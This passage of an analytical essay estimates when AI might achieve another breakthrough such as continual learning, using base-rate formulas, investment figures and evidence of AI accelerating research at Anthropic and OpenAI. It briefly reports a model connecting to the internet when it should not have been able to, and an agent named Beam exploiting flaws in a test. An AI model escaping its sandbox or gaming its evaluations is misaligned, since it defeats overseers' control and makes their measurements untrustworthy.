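The chances in the bottom row depend heavily on the possibility that no breakthrough is missing. They fall to 36% and 20% for someone who rules that out and thinks one missing breakthrough is as likely as two. These are also the chances of having the techniques, not a finished system that uses them.

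Under the same formula, a looser definition of a breakthrough barely changes the chance of getting a useful one. If the list has three past breakthroughs and half of such breakthroughs would be useful, the chance of a useful one within ten years is 32%. If the list has nine and one in six would be useful, the chance is 33%. Adding six small techniques to the list makes another breakthrough look much more likely, but if none of the six is the kind that could help, the chance of getting what AI needs stays about the same.

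The calculation also assumes that each breakthrough has an independent chance of being useful. Sceptics often worry instead that a whole class of techniques is wrong. If there is a 50% chance that no advance of this kind could help, and otherwise any of them would, the ten-year chance of getting the one needed is 26%. That is not far below 32%, but the chance cannot exceed 50%, however many breakthroughs arrive.

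### Schmidhuber's upheaval of 2015

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM, the network design that came before the transformer, tried extrapolating from the dates of the greatest moments in computing in *The New AI* (2003). He listed four: the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage's programmable computer in the 1830s, the theory of computation and the first working programmable computer between 1931 and 1941, and the World Wide Web in 1990.

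The gaps were roughly 200, 100 and 50 years, so the next should be 25, which put the next upheaval in 2015. If each later gap is again half as long, the waits after 1990 add up to

25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50 years.

Infinitely many revolutions would therefore happen by 2040, a moment that Schmidhuber called an "Omega point".

Schmidhuber called his prediction of an upheaval in 2015 "a very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking", and qualified the upheaval with "(if any)". But he was confident that it would involve universal learning algorithms and methods related to his Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. No such upheaval came in 2015. Deep learning was spreading quickly by then, so a generous reader could say that he got the date about right and the technique wrong. But the prediction would not have helped anyone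 work out which technique AI was missing.

The calculation is also hard to disprove, because the person making the list decides which moments to include. If deep learning counts as the upheaval of 2015, the next is due around the middle of 2027. If it doesn't, a defender can replace the web with some other event and get another date. Four moments give only three gaps to calculate from.

In a later paper, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber extended the pattern to more than 40,000 years of human history but warned readers not to trust it too much. He was born in 1963 and wanted to see the Omega point, which might have led him to notice dates that fitted and ignore others. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who had noticed Western printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later, and the Reformation roughly 24 years after that. The same method would have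 led that historian to predict that history would converge in about 1540.

Schmidhuber suggested that people may generally remember the past this way. If history books give the last 50 years as much space as the 100 years before them, and those 100 as much as the 200 before them, important events will always seem to be coming faster and faster.

The lists of AI breakthroughs show the same pattern. Seven of the nine on the longest list date from 2015 or later, which is about a third of the period since 1990. If breakthroughs had arrived at a constant rate, the chance that at least seven of nine would fall in the last third is less than 1%. (The true figure is higher, because nobody chose 2015 as the dividing line before seeing the list.) Either breakthroughs have become more frequent, perhaps because far more people and money now go into AI, or the list leaves out minor advances from the 1990s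 that people have forgotten. In the first case, the formula for nine breakthroughs overestimates the wait for the next one. In the second, there were more than nine breakthroughs, but few people now consider the missing ones important.

The shorter list of six is more consistent with a constant rate. Four of its entries fall in the last third, and a constant rate would put at least four there about 10% of the time.

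### When there is no past success to count

The traditional tool for forecasting something that has never happened, such as AGI or a dependable method of continual learning, is Laplace's rule of succession, because a count of past occurrences cannot be used directly. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) first applied this rule to AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. It treated each year from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, as one attempt. After 64 failures, the rule gave AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

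Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success. If each attempt lasts a year, it implies that AI's founders had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Its forecasts also depend on how long an attempt is assumed to last. Sevilla and Erdil show that after a decade without an earthquake, the chance of another quiet decade is 67% if an attempt lasts ten years and 52% if it lasts one year.

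Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower starting chance, 1/N. In the simplest version, the chance for the next year after n failures is

1 / (N + n).

To choose a starting chance, Davidson looked at groups of comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He found 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which had taken a median of 75 years. Other groups were less encouraging, and he settled on about 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The 1 in 300 estimate gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

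Davidson's method is closely related to Lindy's law. The chance of no success in the next t years is again a/(a + t), but a is now N + n − 1. With N = 300 and n = 64, the forecast is the same as if researchers had already tried for 363 years. The extra 299 years represent the belief that AGI was always likely to be hard.

Davidson also tried measuring attempts by the growth in research work or computation instead of by years, which gave higher estimates. He then took a weighted average of the versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and reached an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

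Davidson's 8% is far below the 58% in the worked example, but the two figures are not directly comparable. He excluded evidence about how close AI had come to AGI so that others could start from his estimate and add that evidence. He also finished the work in March 2021, before ChatGPT, so the 8% is not based on what AI can do now. The 58% is based on the assumption that at most two advances remain, which implies that today's systems are most of the way there.

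The method may be more useful for forecasting a single missing ability. Suppose that researchers have seriously tried for five years, without success, to make language models learn continually, and that their chance in the first year was 1 in 20. The chance of success in the next ten years is then 10/34, or 29%. It rises to 42% if the first-year chance was 1 in 10, and falls to 16% if it was 1 in 50. These inputs are invented, but they concern the ability that AI is supposed to need, whereas a count of past breakthroughs includes advances that would not supply it.

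A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* considers the method useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning. The objection is partly fair, because nobody can say when serious work on continual learning began. But moving the start by a year or two changes the forecast only slightly. The chance of success assumed for the first year matters much more, and it is mostly a judgment about how hard the problem is.

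Davidson also checked what happens if AGI requires several steps in sequence. Success is then much less likely in the early years, but after a few decades the yearly chances are within a factor of two of those in the simpler model. This is because the model treats the number of remaining steps as uncertain, and by then there could be just one. Someone who has evidence of how many remain should use it, which is why a guess like Yudkowsky's can change the forecast so much.

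### Whether breakthroughs can be predicted at all

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large group of experts, says that fundamental breakthroughs are rare and that past trends are a poor guide to when one will happen. It adds that even a breakthrough researchers have already made might take years to produce results.

The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is about as cautious, concluding that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI will gain specific capabilities. It presents four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. A lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs is one possible cause of the stall, while significant breakthroughs contribute to the acceleration. In the scenario where rapid progress continues, developers might overcome weaknesses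 such as poor continual learning with new algorithms or by extending existing methods. The report considers all four plausible and finds little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

This doesn't rule out putting a probability on a breakthrough. Nobody can name the date of Chile's next great earthquake either, yet estimates based on its past earthquakes are useful. But those estimates depend on a fairly stable rate and an agreed definition, and AI breakthroughs have neither. The formulas are better for working out what someone's assumptions imply than for discovering the true rate. For example, someone who thinks AI needs one more transformer-sized advance, and that about three such advances have come since 1990, can't consistently call another very unlikely within ten years without a further reason, such as a low chance that it would be the kind AI needs.

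Expert judgment could supply what the formulas leave out, such as how promising current research looks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study that asked forecasters whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024, which would roughly triple the pace. Those six years included large-scale pre-training, training on human preferences, and reasoning. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The forecasters' estimates rose to 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

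The study had no question about breakthroughs, and faster progress could also come from more computation or many small improvements. There is also little reason to prefer the lower estimate just because it came from superforecasters. They had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. One miss is weak evidence against them, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But the experts behind the 2026 edition were also surprised. In February they listed mathematics that requires novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. Nine months later, Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported.

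## Does today's investment make another breakthrough likely soon?

The forecasts so far use the average rate of past breakthroughs, but AI has far more researchers and money now than it had in 1990. Step 5 of the argument is that this increase changes the rate. The size of the change depends on what the money pays for and how strongly effort affects the rate of breakthroughs.

### Money for data centres and money for ideas

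Global corporate investment in AI reached $581.7 billion in 2025, up from $14.6 billion in 2013, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It doubled about every 2.3 years. But $214 billion of the 2025 total was for mergers and acquisitions, which mostly pay a company's previous owners and need not fund any research. Private investment, such as venture capital, was $345 billion. The largest share of that, $143 billion, went to a category that combines infrastructure, models, research and AI governance, so the figure doesn't show how much went to new ideas.

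These figures exclude the big technology companies' own spending on data centres. Meta expects capital expenditure of $135–145 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026). Four of OpenAI's computing contracts total about $710 billion over several years, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). A data centre costs about the same whether it serves customers, trains a larger model of the existing kind or tests a new idea.

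Computing budgets are a little more informative. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, and roughly half of that was for research and development, including training its next products, according to Stanford HAI's figures. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went into research and experiments rather than the final training of released models. That is a lot of experimenting, but most of it was presumably meant to improve language models rather than replace them.

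The number of researchers has grown more slowly than investment. Nobody has a reliable worldwide count, but submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, rose from 3,240 papers in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025, doubling about every 2.9 years. This is a rough proxy, since one person can submit several papers and the leading companies now publish less of their work.

### A model in which effort matters

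Let λ₀ be the present yearly rate of breakthroughs, and let research effort double every d years. If the rate is proportional to effort raised to the power α, the expected number of breakthroughs in the next t years is

N = λ₀ × (2^(αt/d) − 1) / (α × ln 2 / d),

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N). With α = 0, effort makes no difference and N is simply λ₀t. With α = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate. With α = 0.25, it takes a sixteenfold increase in effort to double the rate.

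The table gives the chance of another breakthrough within five years, starting from three breakthroughs in 36 years (λ₀ = 1/12). The first row is only an illustration. The others use measured growth rates, including that of the computation used to train AI models, which 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* puts at more than fourfold a year.

| Measure of effort | Doubling time | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 1 |
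|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 2 years | 34% | 41% | 67% |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2.9 years | 34% | 38% | 55% |
| Corporate AI investment | 2.3 years | 34% | 40% | 63% |
| Training computation | 6 months | 34% | 67% | almost 100% |

Which row to use depends on whether one thinks breakthroughs come from people (the second row) or from computation (the last row). This choice matters about as much as the value of α.

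The calculation also underestimates the chance of another breakthrough if α is above zero, because it uses the average rate since 1990 as today's rate. If effort raises the rate and effort has grown, today's rate must be above the average. If effort has doubled every two years since 1990 and α is 0.25, three breakthroughs in 36 years imply a present rate of about one every 3.7 years. The chance of another breakthrough within five years is then 82% instead of 41%. With α = 1, the same correction implies about 14 breakthroughs in the next five years, which is hard to believe.

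The dates of past breakthroughs give some idea of α. If α were 1 and effort had doubled every two years, half of the breakthroughs since 1990 should have come in the last two years. None of the six on the middle list did, and the chance of that would be under 2%. An α of about 0.2 fits those six dates best, but anything from zero to nearly 0.5 is reasonably consistent with them. The three on the shortest list (statistical learning, deep learning and large-scale pre-training) are spread almost evenly, which favours a value near zero.

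These estimates are crude, partly because effort did not grow steadily. The estimate of α could also be too low if companies are keeping a recent breakthrough secret, or too high if people have forgotten minor advances from the 1990s. Still, the dates fit a weak effect of effort much better than a proportional one.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have measured the effect of research effort in fields with longer records. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compared progress in several industries with the number of researchers working on it. The density of computer chips had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. The paper found a similar pattern in farming and medicine, and estimated that across the US economy the progress made by a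 given number of researchers halves about every 13 years.

Scott Alexander replies that growing fields usually keep up their pace anyway. The chip industry is a good example for both sides, because progress per researcher collapsed while progress per year did not.

The chip industry's research effort grew eighteenfold over four decades, or about 7% a year, while AI investment has grown by about 36% a year since 2013. If AI research were getting harder only as fast as chip research did, 7% annual growth would hold the rate of breakthroughs steady, and any growth beyond that would raise it. In the illustrative model with α = 1, that increase in difficulty would lower the five-year chance only from 67% to 60%. However, ideas probably get harder to find because researchers have already found the easier ones, not because time has passed, so a field that grows five times as fast may also use up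 its easy ideas faster.

Models of AI companies' own progress tend to assume a stronger effect of effort. One such model, by Ryan Greenblatt, makes the pace of software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × computation^0.45,

where computation means what the company uses for research. If both double, the pace doubles, as with α = 1. If computation grows tenfold and the amount of labour stays the same, the pace grows only 2.8-fold, because somebody still has to think of the experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model to argue that METR gave too little credit to computation when it estimated why Anthropic's research had sped up.

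The exponents are assumptions, and the model covers software progress in general, most of which is small improvements. Running ten times as many experiments reliably finds better settings for a transformer, but it may help much less in finding a replacement for the transformer if nobody knows which experiments to run. More effort could therefore speed up ordinary progress a lot but breakthroughs only a little.

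### How much computation do new ideas need?

Much of the recent progress has come from better methods rather than larger training runs. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some of the best models of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there adds that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

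Kaplan's figures also show how much OpenAI gained from reasoning. o3 had almost the same pre-training loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pre-training run, gained only 10 points.

Outside estimates of algorithmic progress are also high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year, meaning that each year developers need only a sixth as much computation for the same performance. 80,000 Hours uses a figure of about threefold. If training computation grows fourfold a year, algorithms account for 56% of the combined growth on the first estimate (ln 6 / ln 24) and 44% on the second (ln 3 / ln 12). Both figures count better data and hundreds of small adjustments as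 algorithmic progress, so they don't show how much came from breakthroughs.

Computation still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The number of operations used to train a finished model excludes the experiments that came before it. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10^26 operations cost roughly $140 million, about 2% of the $6.8 billion Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. Anthropic could therefore have spent many times as much on finding the method as on using it. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than other companies do, so they may also need more computation for the training itself.

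The best-known breakthroughs took little computation to demonstrate. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two GPUs made for video games. The largest transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. DeepSeek used about $1 million worth of computation for R1's reinforcement learning, according to 80,000 Hours.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is a more systematic study of 36 techniques used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them using no more than eight modern GPUs at once. But among the techniques that took substantial resources, the amount needed was doubling every year.

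The reasoning breakthrough was cheap, but it depended on heavy earlier spending. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward unless the model sometimes gets the right answer. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has less than a 1% chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts, while a model that solves it once in ten tries has a 57% chance. 80,000 Hours says that this kind of training did not seem to work before 2023 because the models' reasoning was too unreliable. DeepSeek's $1 million therefore paid for only the last step, after other people had spent far more on learning how to build a good enough model.

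More computation can also reveal techniques whose benefit grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10% in a small training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale makes new useful algorithms available. If so, spending on data centres would help to find new techniques even if nobody intended it to.

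### Do language models crowd out the alternatives?

In a remark that Afifi-Sabet reprints, François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI. His reasons were that leading companies had stopped publishing their best research and that language models had drawn attention and talent away from everything else.

One approach to AI has crowded out another before. Frank Rosenblatt designed an early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, but by 1971 the field's preference for hand-written rules had pushed this approach aside, as Transformer recounts. Neural networks prevailed decades later. The episode only partly supports Chollet, because neural networks of the 1970s also lacked the data and computation to work well, and more funding would not have provided either.

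Whether crowding out slows the alternatives depends on the amount of effort they get, not just their share. If total effort grows tenfold while the share going to alternatives falls from 20% to 5%, the alternatives still get 2.5 times as much effort as before. They might get less from that effort, though, because the boom also raises salaries and chip prices, and the people who leave the alternatives may be the best ones.

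Several laboratories pursuing alternative approaches have raised large sums. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, in March 2026. Ineffable Intelligence, which the reinforcement learning researcher David Silver launched in 2026, reportedly raised about $1.1 billion to build systems that learn from experience instead of human data.

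That totals a little over $5 billion, about what Meta expects to spend in two weeks of 2026. But $1 billion is a lot of money for testing an idea. At the GPU price above, it would pay for seven training runs of 10^26 operations, or a thousand experiments that each cost as much as R1's reinforcement learning. Investors would hardly have given such sums to laboratories without products before language models became so profitable, so part of the boom's money is reaching the people who expect language models to fail.

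Established companies are also pursuing alternatives. Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for very large models that simulate the world, according to Transformer. If one of the alternatives worked, a language model company could copy it quickly, since it already has the computers and engineers.

Chollet's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. The transformer spread because Google published it, and OpenAI built GPT on it a year later. If Google had kept it secret, other researchers might have taken years to find it themselves. More investment can produce more discoveries and still slow overall progress if each company has to make the same discovery for itself. But secrecy does not always hold rivals back for long. DeepSeek matched many of o1's results within four months, although OpenAI had not published its method.

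The argument that money has crowded out alternatives looks weaker than it did in 2024, when Chollet made his remark and few of these laboratories had much funding. They may lack good ideas or time, but the leading ones can now afford to test the ideas they have.

### What if the spending stops growing?

A slowdown in investment is a realistic possibility. On December 4, 2026, shares in AI companies and their suppliers fell in markets from Seoul to New York after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Infobae reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, almost the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. OpenAI did not confirm this and said its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. Its four computing contracts total about 14 times that annualized revenue.

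80,000 Hours expects growth in investment and research staff to hit limits around 2030, even without a crash. Reinforcement learning also has less room to grow quickly than it did. In 2024 it used a tiny fraction of training computation, so companies could increase it very quickly. It now uses more than half, so it can grow only a little faster than the total.

In the illustrative model, if effort stops growing, the rate of breakthroughs stays at its present level. If effort has only a weak effect on that rate (α = 0.25), the chance of a breakthrough within five years falls from 41% to 34% when effort stops growing, and to 30% when it immediately halves. With a stronger effect (α = 1), the chance falls from 67% to 34% and 19% respectively. So anyone who thinks investment has only a weak effect on breakthroughs should also expect a crash to delay the next one only a little, not by decades.

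There is an exception if ideas are getting harder to find, because a steady rate of breakthroughs may then depend on effort that keeps growing. In an extreme case, the rate has stayed steady only because effort doubled every two years, as difficulty did. If effort then stopped growing while difficulty kept doubling, the rate of breakthroughs would halve every two years. The chance of a breakthrough within five years would be 18%, and the chance of one ever would be 21%. These figures are too pessimistic if difficulty rises with each discovery, because it would then rise more slowly as discoveries became rarer. Still, a steady rate during a boom doesn't guarantee the same rate afterwards.

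The number of chips in use would also keep growing for some time if spending on them levelled off. If chips last five years and spending has doubled every year, the chips in use cost about 1.9 times the latest year's spending. If spending then stays at that level, the total rises to five times a year's spending within four years. Researchers would have about 2.6 times as many chips as when spending stopped growing, even if chips did not improve. A crash could make those chips cheaper to rent, so a laboratory with an unusual idea might be better off than during the boom.

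The most recent fall in investment is a poor test of whether investment affects the pace of breakthroughs, but it doesn't suggest a strong effect. According to Stanford HAI, corporate investment in AI fell from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT and ChatGPT during those years and its first reasoning models the year after. But more than half of the drop was in mergers and acquisitions, and the leading companies' research budgets probably kept growing.

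Earlier busts were much deeper. Governments cut funding for AI in the mid-1970s, and the market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s. Yet statistical learning took over in the decade after the second bust, and the LSTM dates from 1997. 80,000 Hours says AI was "famously dead" in the early 2000s, before researchers combined ideas from the 1970s and 1980s with large amounts of data and computation to produce modern deep learning.

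Research continued through those busts, but many years often passed before computers could make its results useful. A crash now would leave the computers in place, but it could still do harm by scattering experienced teams or making companies less patient. Infobae reports that Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff in December to treat revenue as their "north star", and a company that puts revenue first can easily cut research that might take a decade.

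Companies have also slowed down on purpose. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September after one of them connected to the internet when it should not have been able to. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safety measures. These pauses delay the largest training runs, but researchers can still test ideas on smaller models, which is how the transformer began.

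## Could AI systems find the next breakthrough themselves?

Every forecast so far starts from breakthroughs that people found. If language models can take over part of the search, breakthroughs may come much faster than the historical rate. The models' own defects need not prevent this. A model that can't retain what it learns from its work can still help design a method for lasting learning, if somebody keeps notes on the experiments. Its successors would then have the ability it lacked. So even if language models never reach general intelligence themselves, it may not be far away.

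However, finding the breakthrough may require an ability that current models lack. If models do badly at truly unfamiliar work, as Ilya Sutskever suspects, they might be little help in finding a design unlike anything in their training data.

Joel Becker of METR uses steady exponential trends as his default for forecasting, according to a summary of his talk on the AI Engineer conference website. He allows that slower growth in inputs could flatten the trend, and that another advance like the transformer, or AI that rapidly improves its own software, could make it steeper.

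### Altman's bet

When asked in March 2026 which part of AI was as undervalued as OpenAI had been in 2016, Sam Altman replied, "I bet there is another new architecture to find". He meant a basic network design that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. A reader who transcribed more of the answer for Marcus's blog quotes him as adding that models are finally "smart enough to help". The improvement he was betting on would be very large, since Gundlach and colleagues roughly estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers had cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 352 by 2023.

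Altman did not say that anyone had found such a design. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats the remark as a retreat, because Altman had claimed fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But even if a much better architecture exists, AGI might not require it. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman explains that OpenAI has concentrated on its GPT models and kept its Sora video models, which work very differently, for robotics research.

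### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives the most detailed evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR examined the company from August 12 to October 29 and published its findings on November 5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training computation, past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to METR's list, which the blog thezvi quotes. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

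METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic reported 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, but that calculation left out the newest unreleased models.

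METR attributes roughly 80% of Anthropic's present acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual productivity is not the same as the company's productivity.

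Outsiders can't check most of the assessment. METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said of AI's contribution that "it's hard to say exactly how much". According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to take the estimate seriously.

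METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computation or better algorithms, and found no major ones. It has low confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. If the finding is right, Anthropic can keep improving its models for another year without replacing its present methods. But the index mostly covers work that is easy to check, so METR could have missed a limit that affects other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

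### More computation as an explanation

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. However, companies also use computation for experiments, and Tadepalli objects that METR underestimated how much growth in experimental computation contributed. In Greenblatt's model, a fourfold increase in experimental computation would make research 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45), even if AI did none of the work.

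Companies have more money for computation. Combined revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*.

But experimental computation was presumably growing before October 2025 too, so only growth beyond the earlier trend can explain why progress sped up. Suppose it used to grow threefold a year, just enough to keep the pace of progress steady as ideas got harder to find. If it then grew fivefold in a year, the pace would rise by only 26% ((5/3)^0.45 = 1.26). More computation could therefore explain anything from a small part of the acceleration to nearly all of it, and the company keeps secret the figures needed to work out how much.

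Some of the acceleration also came from people. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research.

Another way to estimate AI's contribution is to ask researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff. To keep the best coding agents for three months, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's people or 30% of its computation. In the model Tadepalli uses, losing 40% of the labour slows research by 24%, so agents worth that sacrifice make research about 1.3 times as fast. The answer about computation implies a factor of only 1.2. Both estimates rest on rough answers to a hypothetical question, but they are far below twelvefold.

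OpenAI's progress is also consistent with a modest speed-up. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's own capabilities index since August 2025. Epoch AI found that the field as a whole has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the two indexes use different tests.

Anthropic's researchers may have gained more. In a July note, METR (2026) examined what an eightfold increase in their code output implied in two extreme cases. In the first, extra code is of little use unless the rest of the research keeps up. Researchers then spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast, and research productivity rises 2.75-fold. In the second, code can easily replace other work. Researchers then spend nearly twice as long coding, so AI only needs to have made coding 4.2 times as fast. Research output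 may therefore have grown much less than eightfold.

So AI has probably sped up research at both companies, but the speedup could be nearer to 1.2 times than to 2 times. A forecast of breakthroughs depends even more on which part of research has sped up. At a rate of three breakthroughs in 36 years, the chance of another within five years is 34%. That chance rises to 57% if AI doubles the rate of breakthroughs, but stays at 34% if AI doubles only the rate of ordinary improvements.

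### Whose ideas were they?

OpenAI asked its researchers where the core ideas behind its two latest flagship models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas and said models had helped implement them, Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of these researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

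This could be an important change, but the evidence is thin. It consists of a few people's memories of conversations, and in a long conversation it is hard to tell whether the researcher or the agent came up with a good idea. Researchers might overlook the agent's contribution, or overstate it because their company sells the product. The ideas also went into another GPT model, so they are evidence that Codex can help improve language models, but only indirect evidence about whether it can help replace them.

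One of the pretraining researchers claimed to know better than the agents which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this advantage would last.

Anthropic's figures also show people in charge. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Infobae. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. People were involved in every task that Anthropic measured.

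If people still have to supply the ideas, they limit how much AI can speed up the whole process. Suppose that a share s of the work towards a breakthrough is coding and running experiments, and AI makes that share k times as fast. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If coding and experiments make up 70% of research work (s = 0.7) and AI makes them 10 times faster (k = 10), research as a whole becomes 2.7 times faster. Even if coding and experiments took no time at all, the speedup could not exceed about 3.3 times, because the other 30% of the work would take as long as before. Agents that succeed at about half of two-to-four-hour tasks can speed up the coding and experiments, but only models that help with ideas and judgment can remove the limit.

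### Choosing experiments

Deciding what to test is closer to having an idea than writing code is. It matters because a laboratory can imagine many more designs than it can test. Suppose one proposed design in 1,000 would be a breakthrough, and a laboratory tests 100 a year, chosen at random. Its chance of finding a breakthrough in a year is about 10%. If AI helps it test 200, the chance rises to 18%. If AI can also recognise promising designs well enough to make each test five times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to 63%. These odds are invented, but they illustrate how much good judgment could add.

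Models did poorly on one test of research judgment. Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare pairs of research proposals written with Claude Opus 4.6, and kept 92 pairs on which they largely agreed. Anthropic estimates that other experienced researchers would agree with these judgments 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have been little better than chance.

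Newer models might do better than the models in Anthropic's test, which had to judge which proposal was better before anyone had done the research. In a laboratory, they could run a small experiment and change course based on the result. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard for breakthroughs, since experts in 2017 might well have preferred capsule networks to the transformer.

### Improving the transformer and replacing it

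AI already improves the systems it runs on. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that AlphaEvolve made one operation inside Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took about 5% of the training time, so no improvement to it could have saved more than that. Many such searches could make a transformer much faster to train without ever producing a different architecture.

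A search for a replacement could begin with the transformer's known weaknesses. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation attention needs. Dubach cites proofs that this scaling and some other defects come from the design itself, so better training cannot remove them. Developers have already built hybrids that combine attention with methods that need less computation for long texts. But a model that reads long texts efficiently might still learn nothing lasting from them, and a proof that attention needs a lot of computation doesn't show that it prevents general intelligence.

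Automatic search works best when a program can score every attempt. If the goal is a transformer that needs less compute, the program can measure the loss and the compute used. For continual learning, somebody first has to decide what a model should remember after months of work, and each full test might take months. Small tests can also miss designs that do better only at large scale, and an agent may exploit flaws in the test, as Beam did. More agents would make more attempts without correcting either problem.

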